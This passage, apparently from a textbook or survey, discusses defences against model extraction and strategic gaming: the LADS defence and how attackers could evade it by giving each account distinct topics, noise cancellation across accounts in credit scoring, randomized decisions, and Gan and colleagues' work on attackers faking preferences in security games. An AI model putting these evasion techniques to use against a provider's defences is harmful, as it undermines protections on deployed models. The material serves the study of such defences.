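LADS removed between 19% and 44% of what the surrogates gained from training. The paper's discussion gives larger reductions for GSM8K than its table shows. In an experiment with images, the defence had little effect unless the sharing was nearly complete. The distance between the surrogate's images and real ones rose from 8.5 without the defence to 9.2 with moderate sharing, 21.1 with strong sharing and 29.8 with full sharing.

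An attacker could avoid the defence by giving each account its own topics, because accounts share random numbers only within a group. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the groups would be difficult to work out. A rough division by subject might be enough, although it would also make each account's queries look less like ordinary use. The honest users who lose out are those with a reason to use many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations, and the researchers recommend giving them separate access.

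This defence has no effect if the scoring function always returns the same score for the same input. A lender who added noise and shared it between accounts could make matters worse. If an attacker uses one account to query the effect of an extra unit of saving and another to query the effect of an extra unit of bills, and both scores contain the same noise, subtracting one score from the other cancels the noise and leaves the true difference of exactly 0.1.

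### Randomizing the decision

A lender can also randomize the decision itself. Suppose it tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of two features gets weight 0.5 and which gets 0.4. A unit of effort on either feature then adds 0.45 to the score on average. The best possible expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.45, however much data the applicant has. The solution gap falls to zero because both features give the same expected gain. An applicant who was guessing between the features already expected 0.45, so randomizing reduces the gains only of applicants who could do better than guessing.

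Random decisions also slow down extraction from yes-or-no answers. Near the cutoff, one lucky approval can send the halving search in the wrong direction, so the attacker has to repeat each query. Random decisions harm honest applicants more than noisy reports do, because two identical people can get different decisions. The lender must also keep applicants from retrying until they are approved, since an applicant with a 20% chance each time has a 67% chance of at least one approval in five tries. It could do this by drawing the random number once per applicant and reusing it.

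### Misleading the learner

A party whose preferences are being learned can also act as if it had different ones. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies this in security games where a defender learns an attacker's preferences, as in the network example. In an example with one guard and two targets, A and B, the defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B.

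A defender who learns these values guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. If the attacker chooses A, the attacker's expected gain is 0.75 and the defender's expected loss is 0.25. If the attacker instead always behaves as if the targets were worth the same, the defender learns this and guards each target half the time. The attacker still chooses A, but the attacker's expected gain is now 1.5 and the defender's expected loss is 0.5.

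Guarding the targets equally is also what the defender would do with no information, to limit the worst possible loss. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, an attacker who is free to imitate any preferences can do no better than lead the defender to a plan that needed no data. More observations don't help the defender, because they only make the surrogate a better copy of the false preferences. The earlier guarantee about contaminated data does not apply, since it holds only when a small fraction of the observations are false.

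The proof leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning, and assumes that the attacker keeps acting on the false preferences afterwards. In the example the attacker loses nothing by doing so, because A is still one of the best choices under those preferences.

The defender can respond by committing in advance to a different use of what it learns. In the example, it could guard target B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must then attack B to stay consistent, and gains only about 0.51, less than it would gain by being truthful. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best such policy when the defender can list the attacker's possible preferences. In randomly generated games, a defender who ignored manipulation usually lost little. The loss became large when the attacker could pretend to want exactly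 what would hurt the defender most, and the best policy then recovered much of that loss.
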